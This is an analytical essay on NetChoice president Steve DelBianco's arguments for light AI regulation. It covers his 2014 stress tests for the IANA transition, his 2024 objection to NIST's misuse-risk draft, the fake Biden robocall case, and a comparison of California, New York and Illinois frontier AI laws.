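# Steve DelBianco on AI policy: light regulation, existing law and competition with China

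## Steve DelBianco, NetChoice and their earlier positions on internet regulation

Steve DelBianco is president and chief executive of NetChoice, a trade association in Washington, D.C., that lobbies and goes to court for internet companies. He and his colleagues argue for light regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). They say that existing laws cover most of the harm AI can do, that new rules written for AI would slow American developers, and that China would gain from the delay. NetChoice's staff developed much of this thinking before the current AI boom, in disputes over online commerce, privacy and the internet's address system.

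### DelBianco and NetChoice

DelBianco founded an IT consulting firm, which a national company bought in 1997, and then helped start two technology policy groups, the Association for Competitive Technology and NetChoice, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Biography*. NetChoice dates from 2001. DelBianco has testified at 25 congressional hearings and more than 100 state legislative hearings, according to NetChoice's profile of him, *Steve DelBianco*. According to the profile, he also sets NetChoice's agenda with its member companies and "protects NetChoice member interests" in international bodies.

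In January 2026 those members included Amazon, Meta, Netflix, OpenAI, PayPal, Snap, Waymo and X. *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts*, a press release from Issue One, which advocates tighter rules for social media, also names Google's parent, Alphabet. Several of these companies build or sell advanced AI, so they have a direct stake in what NetChoice persuades legislators to do about AI.

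NetChoice was small for most of its history. ProPublica's *Netchoice*, a digest of its tax filings, lists revenue of $2.2 million in 2019, $14.6 million in 2021, $34.1 million in 2022 and $15.3 million in 2023, nearly all of it from contributions. Impala's *NetChoice*, an entry in a database of nonprofits, lists $22.6 million for 2024. NetChoice gives some of its money to other campaigners. Issue One found that it gave $580,000 in 2024 to Patriot Voices, which opposed the Kids Online Safety Act, and that this was more than three quarters of what Patriot Voices raised that year.

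The growth coincided with a wave of lawsuits. NetChoice lobbies in Congress and the state capitols, and it often sues over state laws it opposes, usually arguing that they violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. In 2021 it and a second trade association challenged laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts in 2024 on technical grounds related to the plaintiffs' decision to challenge the laws in their entirety. Mike Masnick, who covers the litigation in Techdirt's *ccia* archive, stresses that the justices also treated content moderation as protected speech. The Florida case was heading for trial in June 2026.

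Later suits have mostly concerned children's use of social media, with mixed results. A federal judge struck down Louisiana's age-check law (Biometric Update, *NetChoice wins permanent injunction to Louisiana social media age check law*), and another blocked a Virginia law that capped children's time on social media at an hour a day (Law360, *NetChoice v. Jason S. Miyares*). But in June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio, a ruling that Masnick attacks in Techdirt's *netchoice* archive. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, announced another case, against a law that would make websites display warnings written by the state. By then the association's website listed 27 cases. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which files briefs on the other side, sees these suits as a way for large companies to hide behind a trade association while it makes overbroad claims on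 their behalf.

Some of NetChoice's public statements come from DelBianco's colleagues. Carl Szabo, vice president and general counsel, was its best-known spokesman until he left in September 2024, and he testified in Congress on deepfakes, among other subjects. In NetChoice's farewell announcement, DelBianco credited Szabo with helping the group grow from "a 2-man team." Patrick Hedger, the director of policy, signed the 2025 comment on AI discussed below. Amy Bos is vice president of government affairs. DelBianco runs NetChoice, so he presumably agrees with what they publish, but the wording and examples are theirs. DelBianco himself testified in Congress in 2014 and 2016 on the internet's address system.

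### Permissionless innovation and regulatory humility

The mission statement on NetChoice's *About Us* page says, "The internet has thrived under light-touch regulation." Light-touch regulation means few and narrow rules, usually national ones, which existing agencies apply in their own fields. NetChoice supports its position with an example from its first years. The travel website Orbitz, a founding member, entered a market where federal rules still protected the reservation systems that travel agents used. According to NetChoice's *Policy Positions*, those rules kept booking fees high until the government changed them in 2004. NetChoice concludes that rules outlast the technology they were written for and hurt new companies.

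In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas for an AI action plan. In NetChoice's reply, *Request for Information on an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, Hedger (2025) wrote that the country does not need a "radical new approach" to AI. He instead recommended two principles from the country's past, permissionless innovation and regulatory humility.

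Hedger takes his definition of permissionless innovation from a 2016 checklist for policymakers by Adam Thierer and Michael Wilt, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Under this principle, people may try out new technologies and business models by default. Anyone who wants to stop them, including a regulator, has the burden of making "a compelling case" that the invention will do serious harm to society. Otherwise, the experiment continues and the government deals with any problems afterwards.

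Hedger calls for regulatory humility, by which he means that regulators should stop trying to predict the future or prevent every possible misuse of a technology, because they will block good uses in the process. When a problem appears, he wants the response to be "targeted, incremental, and sectoral." In practice that means a narrow rule from an agency that already knows the field, such as the Food and Drug Administration for AI in medicine. He also asks for stable policy, including on tax and energy, because sudden changes discourage investment.

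Hedger's example is the Ford Model T. He writes that if all of today's car regulations had applied to it, the automobile industry as we know it would very probably not exist. That seems right, and it is a fair objection to writing a full set of rules for a product that is still developing. But it proves less than he needs. Nobody in 1908 had to choose between every modern rule and none, and requiring decent brakes would hardly have killed the industry. People also died during the long wait for seat belts, and those deaths belong in the same calculation. Fixing problems later works well when the harm is easy to see and possible to undo. People who want AI rules in advance doubt that AI's worst harms are like that, and the history of the car can't show whether they are right.

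The comment's principles also overlap with the interests of NetChoice's members. Hedger asks the government to act immediately to settle its antitrust cases against the big technology companies, arguing that litigation distracts them from the AI race. He lists Google, Amazon and Meta among the companies under investigation or in court. He also states as fact that current AI systems detect deepfake audio with 99 percent success. His source is a news article about a claim by Pindrop, a security company that was on NetChoice's membership list in January 2026. Both the antitrust argument and the 99 percent figure could still be correct, but a trade association will tend to choose principles and evidence that suit its members, which is a reason to discount its claims a little.

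### Who should oversee the internet's address system

DelBianco's own reasoning about who should control a technology is clearest in his testimony a decade earlier on the internet's address system.

People reach a website by a name, such as example.com, while computers use a number. For this to work the same way everywhere, somebody has to keep the master records of who runs .com or .uk and who holds which blocks of numbers. *US Congress Hearing All Positive On IANA Transition Process* (Ermert, 2016) describes the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) as a set of central databases for such names, numbers and technical parameters. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit that the US government established in 1998, maintains these databases and hosts the process that makes policy for domain names. Companies, engineers and civil-society groups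 share in its decisions, and governments give advice through their own committee. People in the field call this the multistakeholder model.

Until 2016, ICANN did the IANA work under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. The contract gave the US government more power than its text suggests, because ICANN knew it could lose the work. In March 2014, NTIA announced that it would give up this role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place.

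DelBianco supported ending American custody of the IANA contract, which some American politicians thought reckless. DelBianco (2014), in *Ensuring the Security, Stability, Resilience, and Freedom of the Global Internet*, told a House subcommittee that it was "not sustainable for the U.S. to retain its unique role forever." He noted that the Clinton administration had promised in 1998 to hand the system over to the private sector, and he also pointed to foreign pressure. In a statement to the United Nations in July 2010, China's government had asked a UN forum to take up the "unilateral control of the Critical Internet Resources," which DelBianco explained was a reference to the American role. China wanted the work moved to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency where governments decide. India, Brazil and South Africa also wanted a UN role, and proposed a new UN body in 2011.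 Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about the extent of American surveillance had nothing to do with domain names, but they made any American privilege on the internet harder to defend.

On this view, the American role was supposed to keep governments away from the address system, but it had become other governments' best argument for taking over.

Ending the IANA contract also carried risks, and DelBianco spent most of his testimony on them. Under a 2009 agreement called the Affirmation of Commitments, ICANN had promised to submit to regular outside reviews, but it could quit on 120 days' notice. Only the fear of losing the contract kept it from quitting. In 2009, NetChoice had wanted the US to extend its earlier oversight to give ICANN time to build permanent checks on itself. Without the contract, ICANN might drop the reviews, or governments might slowly gain control of it from inside.

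To find the weak points, DelBianco proposed what he called stress tests. He compared them to winter driving, where being careful is a good principle but a driver also needs to know what to do when the car spins sideways on snow. Each test starts with a specific bad event, however unlikely. The planners ask how the existing and proposed arrangements would each handle it. If the proposed one would do worse, they add a safeguard while the US still has leverage. In one of his eight examples, Russia annexes the rest of Ukraine and asks ICANN to point Ukraine's .ua domain at a server in Russia.

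In his first scenario, ICANN cancels the Affirmation of Commitments. The planners' answer was to write the Affirmation's main promises and four periodic reviews into ICANN's bylaws, and to let the wider community of participants veto bylaw changes. The Affirmation itself could then end. DelBianco (2016) argued in *Privatizing the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority* that it should, because resentful governments would next attack a leftover bilateral deal with the United States.

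In another scenario, the governments' advisory committee started to decide by majority vote. It gave formal advice only by consensus, meaning that no government objected, but it could change its own procedures. Because ICANN's board had to look for a mutually acceptable solution whenever it rejected the committee's advice, a majority of governments could then press the board into negotiations over almost anything. DelBianco imagined them demanding the suspension of a domain called .corrupt because it refused to remove sites that criticized governments. Censorship would then happen at the root of the internet and affect every user in the world, whereas until then a government could block sites only within its own borders.

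The remedy was a bylaw under which only consensus advice triggers the board's duty to negotiate. Many governments on the committee opposed it. In return, they got a higher threshold for rejecting their advice. The board would need 60 percent of its votes rather than a simple majority, which in practice meant ten votes instead of nine. DelBianco thought the bylaw was worth requiring one extra vote.

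By 2016 the planners had added 29 tests to his eight. Their final plan let the community veto budgets, take the board to binding independent review, and remove directors individually or all together, with removals enforceable in court. DelBianco told Congress that the plan met NTIA's conditions. He was not a neutral judge, since he had led the group that applied the tests, but he conceded that the new powers could not fully protect ICANN against outside shocks. The other witnesses at the March 2016 hearing were also favorable. Ermert records one caution, from the former US official David Gross, who said nobody could assume that governments had stopped trying to gain control.

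The US government let the contract expire on 30 September 2016, and ICANN has run the address system without it since.

This episode is in some tension with the advice Hedger gave nine years later, when he told regulators not to try to foresee misuse. DelBianco had asked planners to anticipate misuse, in scenarios he himself called unlikely, and to put safeguards in place before anything went wrong. He also endorsed a statement from ICANN's business members, whose policy work he chaired, that a corporation's board must put the corporation first, so trust in its current directors is not enough. NetChoice could answer that the address system has a single root, where one mistake affects everyone, whereas AI developers compete and their customers can leave. That difference is real, but it also means that the case for foresight depends on how concentrated the power is and how hard an error would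 be to reverse, and both are debatable for the most capable AI systems.

### A national privacy law in place of state laws

In 2014 DelBianco told Congress that NetChoice's members needed an address system that "works the same around the globe." NetChoice also wants uniform privacy rules within the United States, and on this issue it asks for new legislation. Congress has never passed a general privacy statute, so states have written their own. Hedger calls these laws a "fragmented patchwork." Companies must track definitions of personal data and rules on consent that differ between states such as California, Virginia and Colorado. He argues that this burdens small firms most, because they can't afford specialist lawyers, and that it gives consumers different rights depending on where they live. He also considers it a problem for AI, because developers need data to train their models.

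NetChoice has drafted a model federal law to replace the patchwork. As Hedger summarizes it, the draft would cover organizations that handle data on more than 10,000 people. These organizations would have to tell people about breaches of sensitive information, let them see and delete their data, and let them opt out of its sale to third parties. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the law against businesses and the Justice Department against noncommercial bodies, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. Companies could show compliance by following approved guidelines that industry writes.

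Hedger calls preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, the most important clause. States could help enforce the national standard but could no longer set their own. His complaints about cost and confusion support having one standard, but they don't establish how strict it should be, since a strict federal law would end the patchwork just as well as a mild one. Under preemption, residents of states with stronger protections than NetChoice's draft would lose those protections. Congress could avoid that by setting a federal minimum and letting states go further, but companies would then still face different rules in different states, which is what NetChoice most wants to end, in privacy law and now in AI.

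## The 2024 objection to federal guidance on AI misuse

On 9 September 2024, DelBianco signed NetChoice's comment on a government draft about the misuse of powerful AI models. The draft came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes mostly voluntary technical standards and guidance. NIST released the draft on 26 July, with comments due by 9 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

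### What the draft asked of developers

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) covers large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The definition comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The guidance addresses the deliberate use of such models to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, to attack computer systems, or to make sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. It leaves bias, discrimination and false outputs to other guidance.

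Its seven objectives follow a model from planning to use. Before building the model, a developer should list who might misuse it and how, and estimate its abilities from those of existing models. The developer should also decide how much risk to accept, given the benefits, and protect the model from theft. After building it, the developer should measure its dangerous abilities and have a "red team" of outside experts try to get around its safeguards. The developer should release the model only when the risk is within the chosen limit, and then watch for misuse and publish regular reports.

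The institute called the objectives "aspirational" and the practices "suggested," and developers could substitute other practices. It attached no penalties.

DelBianco quotes one line to show how far the draft went: "Stop development if a model displays significant misuse risk." The line is a row heading in an appendix table of example safeguards that developers "can consider." According to the text beside it, if other available safeguards are not enough, "it may be appropriate" to change the development plan significantly or not to build the model. DelBianco calls the line a safeguard and cites the page, but he omits this condition. A better quotation would have been the institute's recommendation in the main text that developers "adjust or halt further development" until they have the risk of theft under control. He had good reason to raise stopping, since it was part of the guidance, but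 the draft contains no general instruction to stop.

### DelBianco's case against the draft

DelBianco begins with a problem the institute itself had listed: "It is difficult to accurately emulate threat actors and misuse." Real attackers may have more time or rarer skills than the testers. He complains that NIST "sets these challenges aside" and tells developers to anticipate misuse anyway. This is a little unfair, because several recommendations respond to the problem. For example, one is that a developer with an uncertain forecast should measure the model repeatedly during development. And if misuse is hard to predict, a developer can underestimate the danger as easily as exaggerate it.

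Others in the industry read the same list of difficulties and asked for changes. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" wherever it could not yet give technical guidance. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, praised the draft in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) and asked the institute to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context.

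DelBianco also argues that much of American industry would never have developed if the government had applied this "risk-avoidance approach" to earlier technologies. He doesn't name a technology, which makes the claim hard to check. The institute asked developers to weigh a model's benefits and to count only the risk it adds beyond the tools criminals already have. Cars and fertilizer would probably pass that test, although they would fail a rule against anything a criminal can use, since people have escaped in cars and made bombs from fertilizer.

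Most of the weight falls on the existing-law argument. An AI system must obey the same rules as any other technology in its sector, DelBianco writes, so the idea of a lawless "wild west" is "simply false." He gives these examples:

| Field | Laws DelBianco names | What they govern |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act; Food and Drug Administration guidelines | Privacy of medical records; safety of drugs and medical devices |
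| Finance | Fair Credit Reporting Act; Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit reports; discrimination in lending |
| Education | Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act | Privacy of student records |
| Elections | Federal criminal law | Lies about when, where or how to vote that aim to stop people voting |
| Consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair and deceptive business practices |
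| Jobs, credit and housing | Civil Rights Act; Fair Housing Act; Americans with Disabilities Act | Discrimination |
| Reputation | Defamation and "false light" claims | False or misleading portrayals of a person |

Szabo (2024) had already given a House subcommittee almost the same passage in March, in *Testimony of Carl Szabo*. By signing the later version, DelBianco made it his own position as well.

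DelBianco concedes that current law may not cover every possible harm, and that "thoughtful, targeted updates" may be warranted to fill particular gaps. Szabo had named two gaps, AI-altered sexual images of real children and sexual deepfakes of adults, and had recommended a bill for each. DelBianco does not mention them, although the NIST draft covered both kinds of image.

The laws DelBianco lists show that AI does not operate outside the law, but they have little to do with the risks in the draft. Four of them are about discrimination, which the institute had expressly excluded, and he names no law on weapons or hacking, which were among the institute's chief concerns. Making a biological weapon and breaking into a computer are both federal crimes, but those laws punish the attacker and generally require nothing in advance from the company whose model the attacker used. DelBianco's claim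 that current law is "well-equipped to prevent and remedy the highest-risk AI failures" therefore goes well beyond the evidence he gives.

He is more persuasive on how voluntary guidance becomes binding in practice, for which he gives five routes:

- Federal agencies require compliance with NIST standards in their contracts.
- State and local governments turn the standards into law.
- Courts use them to decide how careful a company should have been.
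- Foreign governments copy them into rules that American companies must follow abroad.
- Investors and insurers insist on them.

The law firm Crowell & Moring similarly warned in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) that another voluntary NIST draft could become "a de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. NIST's AI center has since agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI during procurement.

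Each route still depends on somebody else's decision, and NetChoice would normally welcome an insurer's decision as a market judgment. The route through the courts also fits badly with the existing-law argument, because anyone who would rather have courts than regulators police AI has some use for guidance like this. In a negligence suit, someone has to decide what a careful developer would have done. Published guidance makes that easier, and developers who followed it can cite it in their defense.

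DelBianco concludes that only Congress can create such a framework, and he cites three Supreme Court rulings. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court rejected a federal plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, and in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) it rejected the cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt. Both times it held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of such economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

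All three cases were about government actions with legal force, but nobody had to follow the NIST draft. A court could apply the rulings to the draft only if it first accepted that the five routes make it binding, and none of the three decisions establishes that. DelBianco also describes NIST's governing act as mainly concerned with measurement standards and industrial competitiveness. He does not discuss the National AI Initiative Act, which NIST cited as a basis for the draft and in which Congress directed it to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It is debatable whether advice to halt development belongs in such a framework, and DelBianco would have had a better legal objection if he had argued that it does not.

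In one section of the comment, DelBianco objects to a definition of AI-generated content proposed by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The definition is so broad that a campaign might have to put a disclaimer on an honest advertisement because software had cropped a photograph. Szabo had used the same examples in March against a bill in Iowa. The complaint is sensible, but the NIST draft had no rule on labeling political advertisements.

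### The fake Biden robocall

Szabo's testimony to Congress included an example of existing law dealing with AI misuse. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had used AI to make it. Szabo said the case showed "the resilience of our existing legal and collaborative frameworks." The security company Pindrop had traced the audio to ElevenLabs, a maker of voice-cloning software, which suspended the account. Szabo also listed several state and federal laws that applied.

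DelBianco misdated the call to January 2023 and wrongly said that the fake Biden had announced his withdrawal from the race for health reasons. One law on his list, as he described it, bans false reports that a candidate has withdrawn, so it would not have covered what the call actually said. The legal cases had barely started when he testified.

The FCC had ruled in February 2024 on how existing limits on artificial voices in robocalls apply to AI. In September it fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 for disguising the source of the calls. They appeared to come from a prominent local Democrat, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Lingo Telecom, which delivered the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. A good human impressionist who used the same false number could have faced the same fine.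 DelBianco expects existing law to work this way, with a general rule that covers the conduct whatever tool is used.

Kramer had 30 days to pay the FCC's fine before the agency turned to the Justice Department, CyberScoop reported, but he said he would not pay, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held, in the FCC's dispute with AT&T and Verizon, that the agency may issue such fines without a jury, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The justices reasoned that a fine is only a statement of the agency's views and does not settle the dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026).

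Someone who refuses to pay can therefore wait for the Justice Department to sue and then have the whole case tried from the beginning, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). Nobody can make Kramer pay the $6 million until the department wins such a case against him. The department has previously won a judgment against another robocaller who had disguised his number, according to its *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction Against Man*.

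New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted making the calls and told jurors that he had meant them as a warning about AI. They acquitted him on every count in June 2025. According to CBS News, the defense argued, among other things, that the message never included Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. Neither argument depends on the use of AI, so an AI-specific law might not have led to a conviction either.

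In the last case, the League of Women Voters and three voters sued Kramer under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, two state laws on political messages and a federal law on telephone calls. Kramer never appeared, so the court took the plaintiffs' factual claims as true. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge explained that his acquittal did not protect him, because civil claims need less proof. She recommended $7,500 for each of the three voters. The district judge accepted the report, according to The Center Square. His judgment in late 2025 also permanently bars Kramer from making similar robocalls in any US election, the League of Women Voters announced.

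Szabo was right that laws already in force covered the call. But after almost two years, they had led to an injunction, a $1 million payment from a phone company and an award of $22,500 to three people who had recognized the fake and voted anyway. The laws also did not stop Kramer, who the League says needed only 36 hours to create and send the messages. That record may be acceptable for a telephone hoax.

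### Liability after harm and duties before it

The institute was concerned with much larger harms, for which the main objection to relying on existing law is that courts act after the event. They can't compensate the dead, and the threat of prison doesn't deter an attacker who expects to die.

The threat of lawsuits might still make developers careful, but it works poorly when a disaster is rare and enormous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $10 billion sells a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so society would gain from spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can lose no more than the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. If it cares only about money, it will spend at most $1 million a year on prevention. It may spend less if it thinks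 nobody could prove its model made the difference.

The best reply is that prevention already happens, and in places where it works better. Some of the rules on DelBianco's list apply in advance, such as the Food and Drug Administration's review of many medical devices before they go on sale. The U.S. AI Safety Institute itself wrote that controls on dangerous materials may matter much more to the real risk than a model does. Developers also take precautions. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey, describes how they filter training data, monitor use, restrict access and test models before release. A legal duty written too early could also force everyone to run tests that don't work. In 2024, the institute itself called methods for evaluating safeguards "nascent."

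This is a reasonable answer for biological weapons, as long as the controls on materials work. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, where an attacker needs little more than a computer. It is also a better argument against binding rules than against the NIST draft, which described precautions much like those developers now take and let them decide how much risk to accept. DelBianco cites the Food and Drug Administration's rules as evidence that the current system works, but government approval before sale is far stricter than anything the institute proposed.

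### Anticipating misuse in 2014 and 2024

In 2014 DelBianco urged Congress to plan for unlikely abuses of the internet's address system before the United States gave up its role, but in 2024 he faulted NIST for starting its guidance on AI misuse with "Anticipate potential misuse risk." The two exercises are very similar. Each of his stress tests took a specific bad event and compared how the old and new arrangements would handle it. NIST suggested drills and asked developers to describe a specific attacker and task, then compare what the attacker could do with and without the model.

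There is a good case that DelBianco was consistent, because it makes sense to want strict checks on whoever controls a technology and few limits on the people who build it. The internet has a single address system, whereas AI has competing developers. Washington also held a contract for the address system that it could refuse to give up, while NIST had no such leverage over AI developers. The 2014 safeguards were vetoes and reviews, which left the address system running, but the NIST draft included the option of not building a model at all. DelBianco also worried about government power both times. In 2014 he feared that governments would capture ICANN, and in 2024 he wrote that Biden's order exposed AI investment to a shutdown "at the whims of government bureaucrats."

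A small change of wording suggests that DelBianco did not object to foresight in general. Szabo had told Congress that AI brings risks "that we must carefully navigate," which became risks "that we must anticipate and navigate" in the comment DelBianco signed.

DelBianco's objections to NIST's authority and to halting development are consistent with his earlier work, but his complaint that misuse is hard to predict contradicts it. In 2014, he thought it worth testing a scenario in which Russia annexed the rest of Ukraine and then demanded control of Ukraine's web domain, even though nobody could say whether that would happen.

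### What became of the draft

The institute published a second version in January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented on the first, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Some of the changes moved toward DelBianco's position, though there is no sign that his comment caused them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) uses the word "voluntary" in its opening sentence, and its first objective is now to "identify" misuse risk instead of to "anticipate" it. The table still has a row about stopping development, but the last resort is now "delaying the development of the model" instead of never building it. The institute also put more stress on marginal risk, meaning the danger that a model adds to what already exists. But it also added long appendices on chemical, biological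 and cyber misuse.

Five days after the release, President Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110. Comments on the second draft closed in March 2025, and NIST seems never to have finished it. NIST has published later papers in the same numbered series, but a year later its web page for these documents, *Guidelines* (2024), still listed only the second draft.

The institute has survived under other names. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" (SI) as its term for AI. The center works with companies through voluntary standards and agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments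 on a new draft, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, and the 2025 draft had recommended measuring it as one way to judge the risk of misuse.

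## State AI laws and the call for one national rule

DelBianco warned in 2024 that states would turn NIST's voluntary guidance into law, and to some extent he was right. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require large developers of the most capable AI models to explain publicly how they use national standards to manage severe risks. They don't have to follow any particular standard, but the state can fine them for misdescribing what they do.

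NetChoice wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a single national rule. Hedger has made most of the arguments for this, and New York's law, which he tried to stop, is a good test of them.

### The request to veto the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, the bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train models. It would have required them to publish safety plans with "reasonable protections," report incidents, and hold back any model that their own tests showed to pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Assembly Member Alex Bores, the bill's main champion, said companies had not kept the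 voluntary safety promises they made to the White House in 2023.

In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) urged Governor Kathy Hochul to reject the bill. He wrote that AI services operate across state lines, so a "potentially contradictory web of state laws" would be a compliance nightmare and put New York companies at a disadvantage. He also argued that the bill blamed developers for other people's crimes, when nobody holds a carmaker liable for a driver who speeds or a software company liable for a criminal who writes a fraudulent letter on a word processor.

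Hedger found the bill's duties too vague to follow because it relied on words such as "reasonable" and "appropriately," and because the developer of a general-purpose technology can't foresee every misuse. He also argued that making companies describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts. He cited *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court agreed with NetChoice that California compels speech when it makes businesses give opinions on the potential harms of their websites.

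### What New York enacted

Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces all of the original text and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of what they were. Developers no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing a model, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

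The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages such risks, and a report with each new model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

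The objection about liability mostly no longer applies. The attorney general can fine a large developer for failing to publish or report, for making false statements, or for breaking its own framework. If a terrorist misuses the model, the act doesn't make the developer liable for the attack or give victims a right to sue. Carmakers aren't liable for speeding drivers, but they must report safety defects to the government, and the act's duties are closer to that requirement. The duties are also clearer than before, although lawyers can still argue over what is "foreseeable and material."

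The speech objection remains, because companies must still write about the dangers of their products. But *Bonta* concerned a law on children's online safety, and it doesn't bind courts in New York. The suit against New York that Foster announced in November 2026 challenges the law on warning messages, not the RAISE Act.

### One developer in three states

OpenAI, a NetChoice member, earns far more than $500 million a year, so all three state laws apply to it in full. The table compares what the laws require, using the statutory texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York amendment and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

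| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Computing power used to train the model | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Yearly revenue at which full duties apply | Over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
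| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration and fees | None | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

Most of these duties overlap. The frameworks must cover the same ten topics in nearly the same words, although New York requires them "in detail." OpenAI could write one framework to New York's standard and use it in all three states. It could also use the same model reports in all three if it added the machine-readable summaries that Illinois requires. The reporting deadlines differ, but California's 15 days is a maximum, so a company that always reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines.

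Illinois also requires an annual audit, which has "no analog in California or New York law," according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York and Illinois each require companies to register and pay a share of the state's administrative costs. A company that failed to report one incident could owe $3 million in fines across the three states, or $7 million if it had done the same before. But the original New York bill alone allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

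None of the three laws forbids what another requires. In this case, the web of laws that Hedger calls "potentially contradictory" is closer to one law enacted three times.

The laws could still diverge. New York's new AI office may add reporting requirements, California must review its definitions every year, and three attorneys general may interpret the same words differently. This risk is a better argument for a national rule than the current cost of compliance. State legislators seem to have taken the risk seriously. All three laws let regulators accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports, though Illinois does so only if the federal rules also require audits. California and Illinois also bar their cities from regulating frontier models.

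### Small firms and the wider patchwork

When President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, Hedger said small businesses and startups would "greatly struggle" under fifty sets of rules, according to NetChoice's *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork*. The frontier laws place few requirements on such companies. In New York, a business that only uses other developers' models or builds applications on them is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A smaller company that trains its own frontier model must publish basic facts about it and report incidents, but the main fines in all three states apply only to large developers.

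More companies will cross the computing threshold as training runs grow. Only a handful of models exceed it today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Small firms would still be exempt from the heaviest duties because of the revenue threshold.

NetChoice has a stronger case against state laws on how businesses use AI, because these can apply to ordinary employers and shops. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association allied with NetChoice. On one day in September 2026, California's governor signed 13 AI bills, including one that stops employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone.

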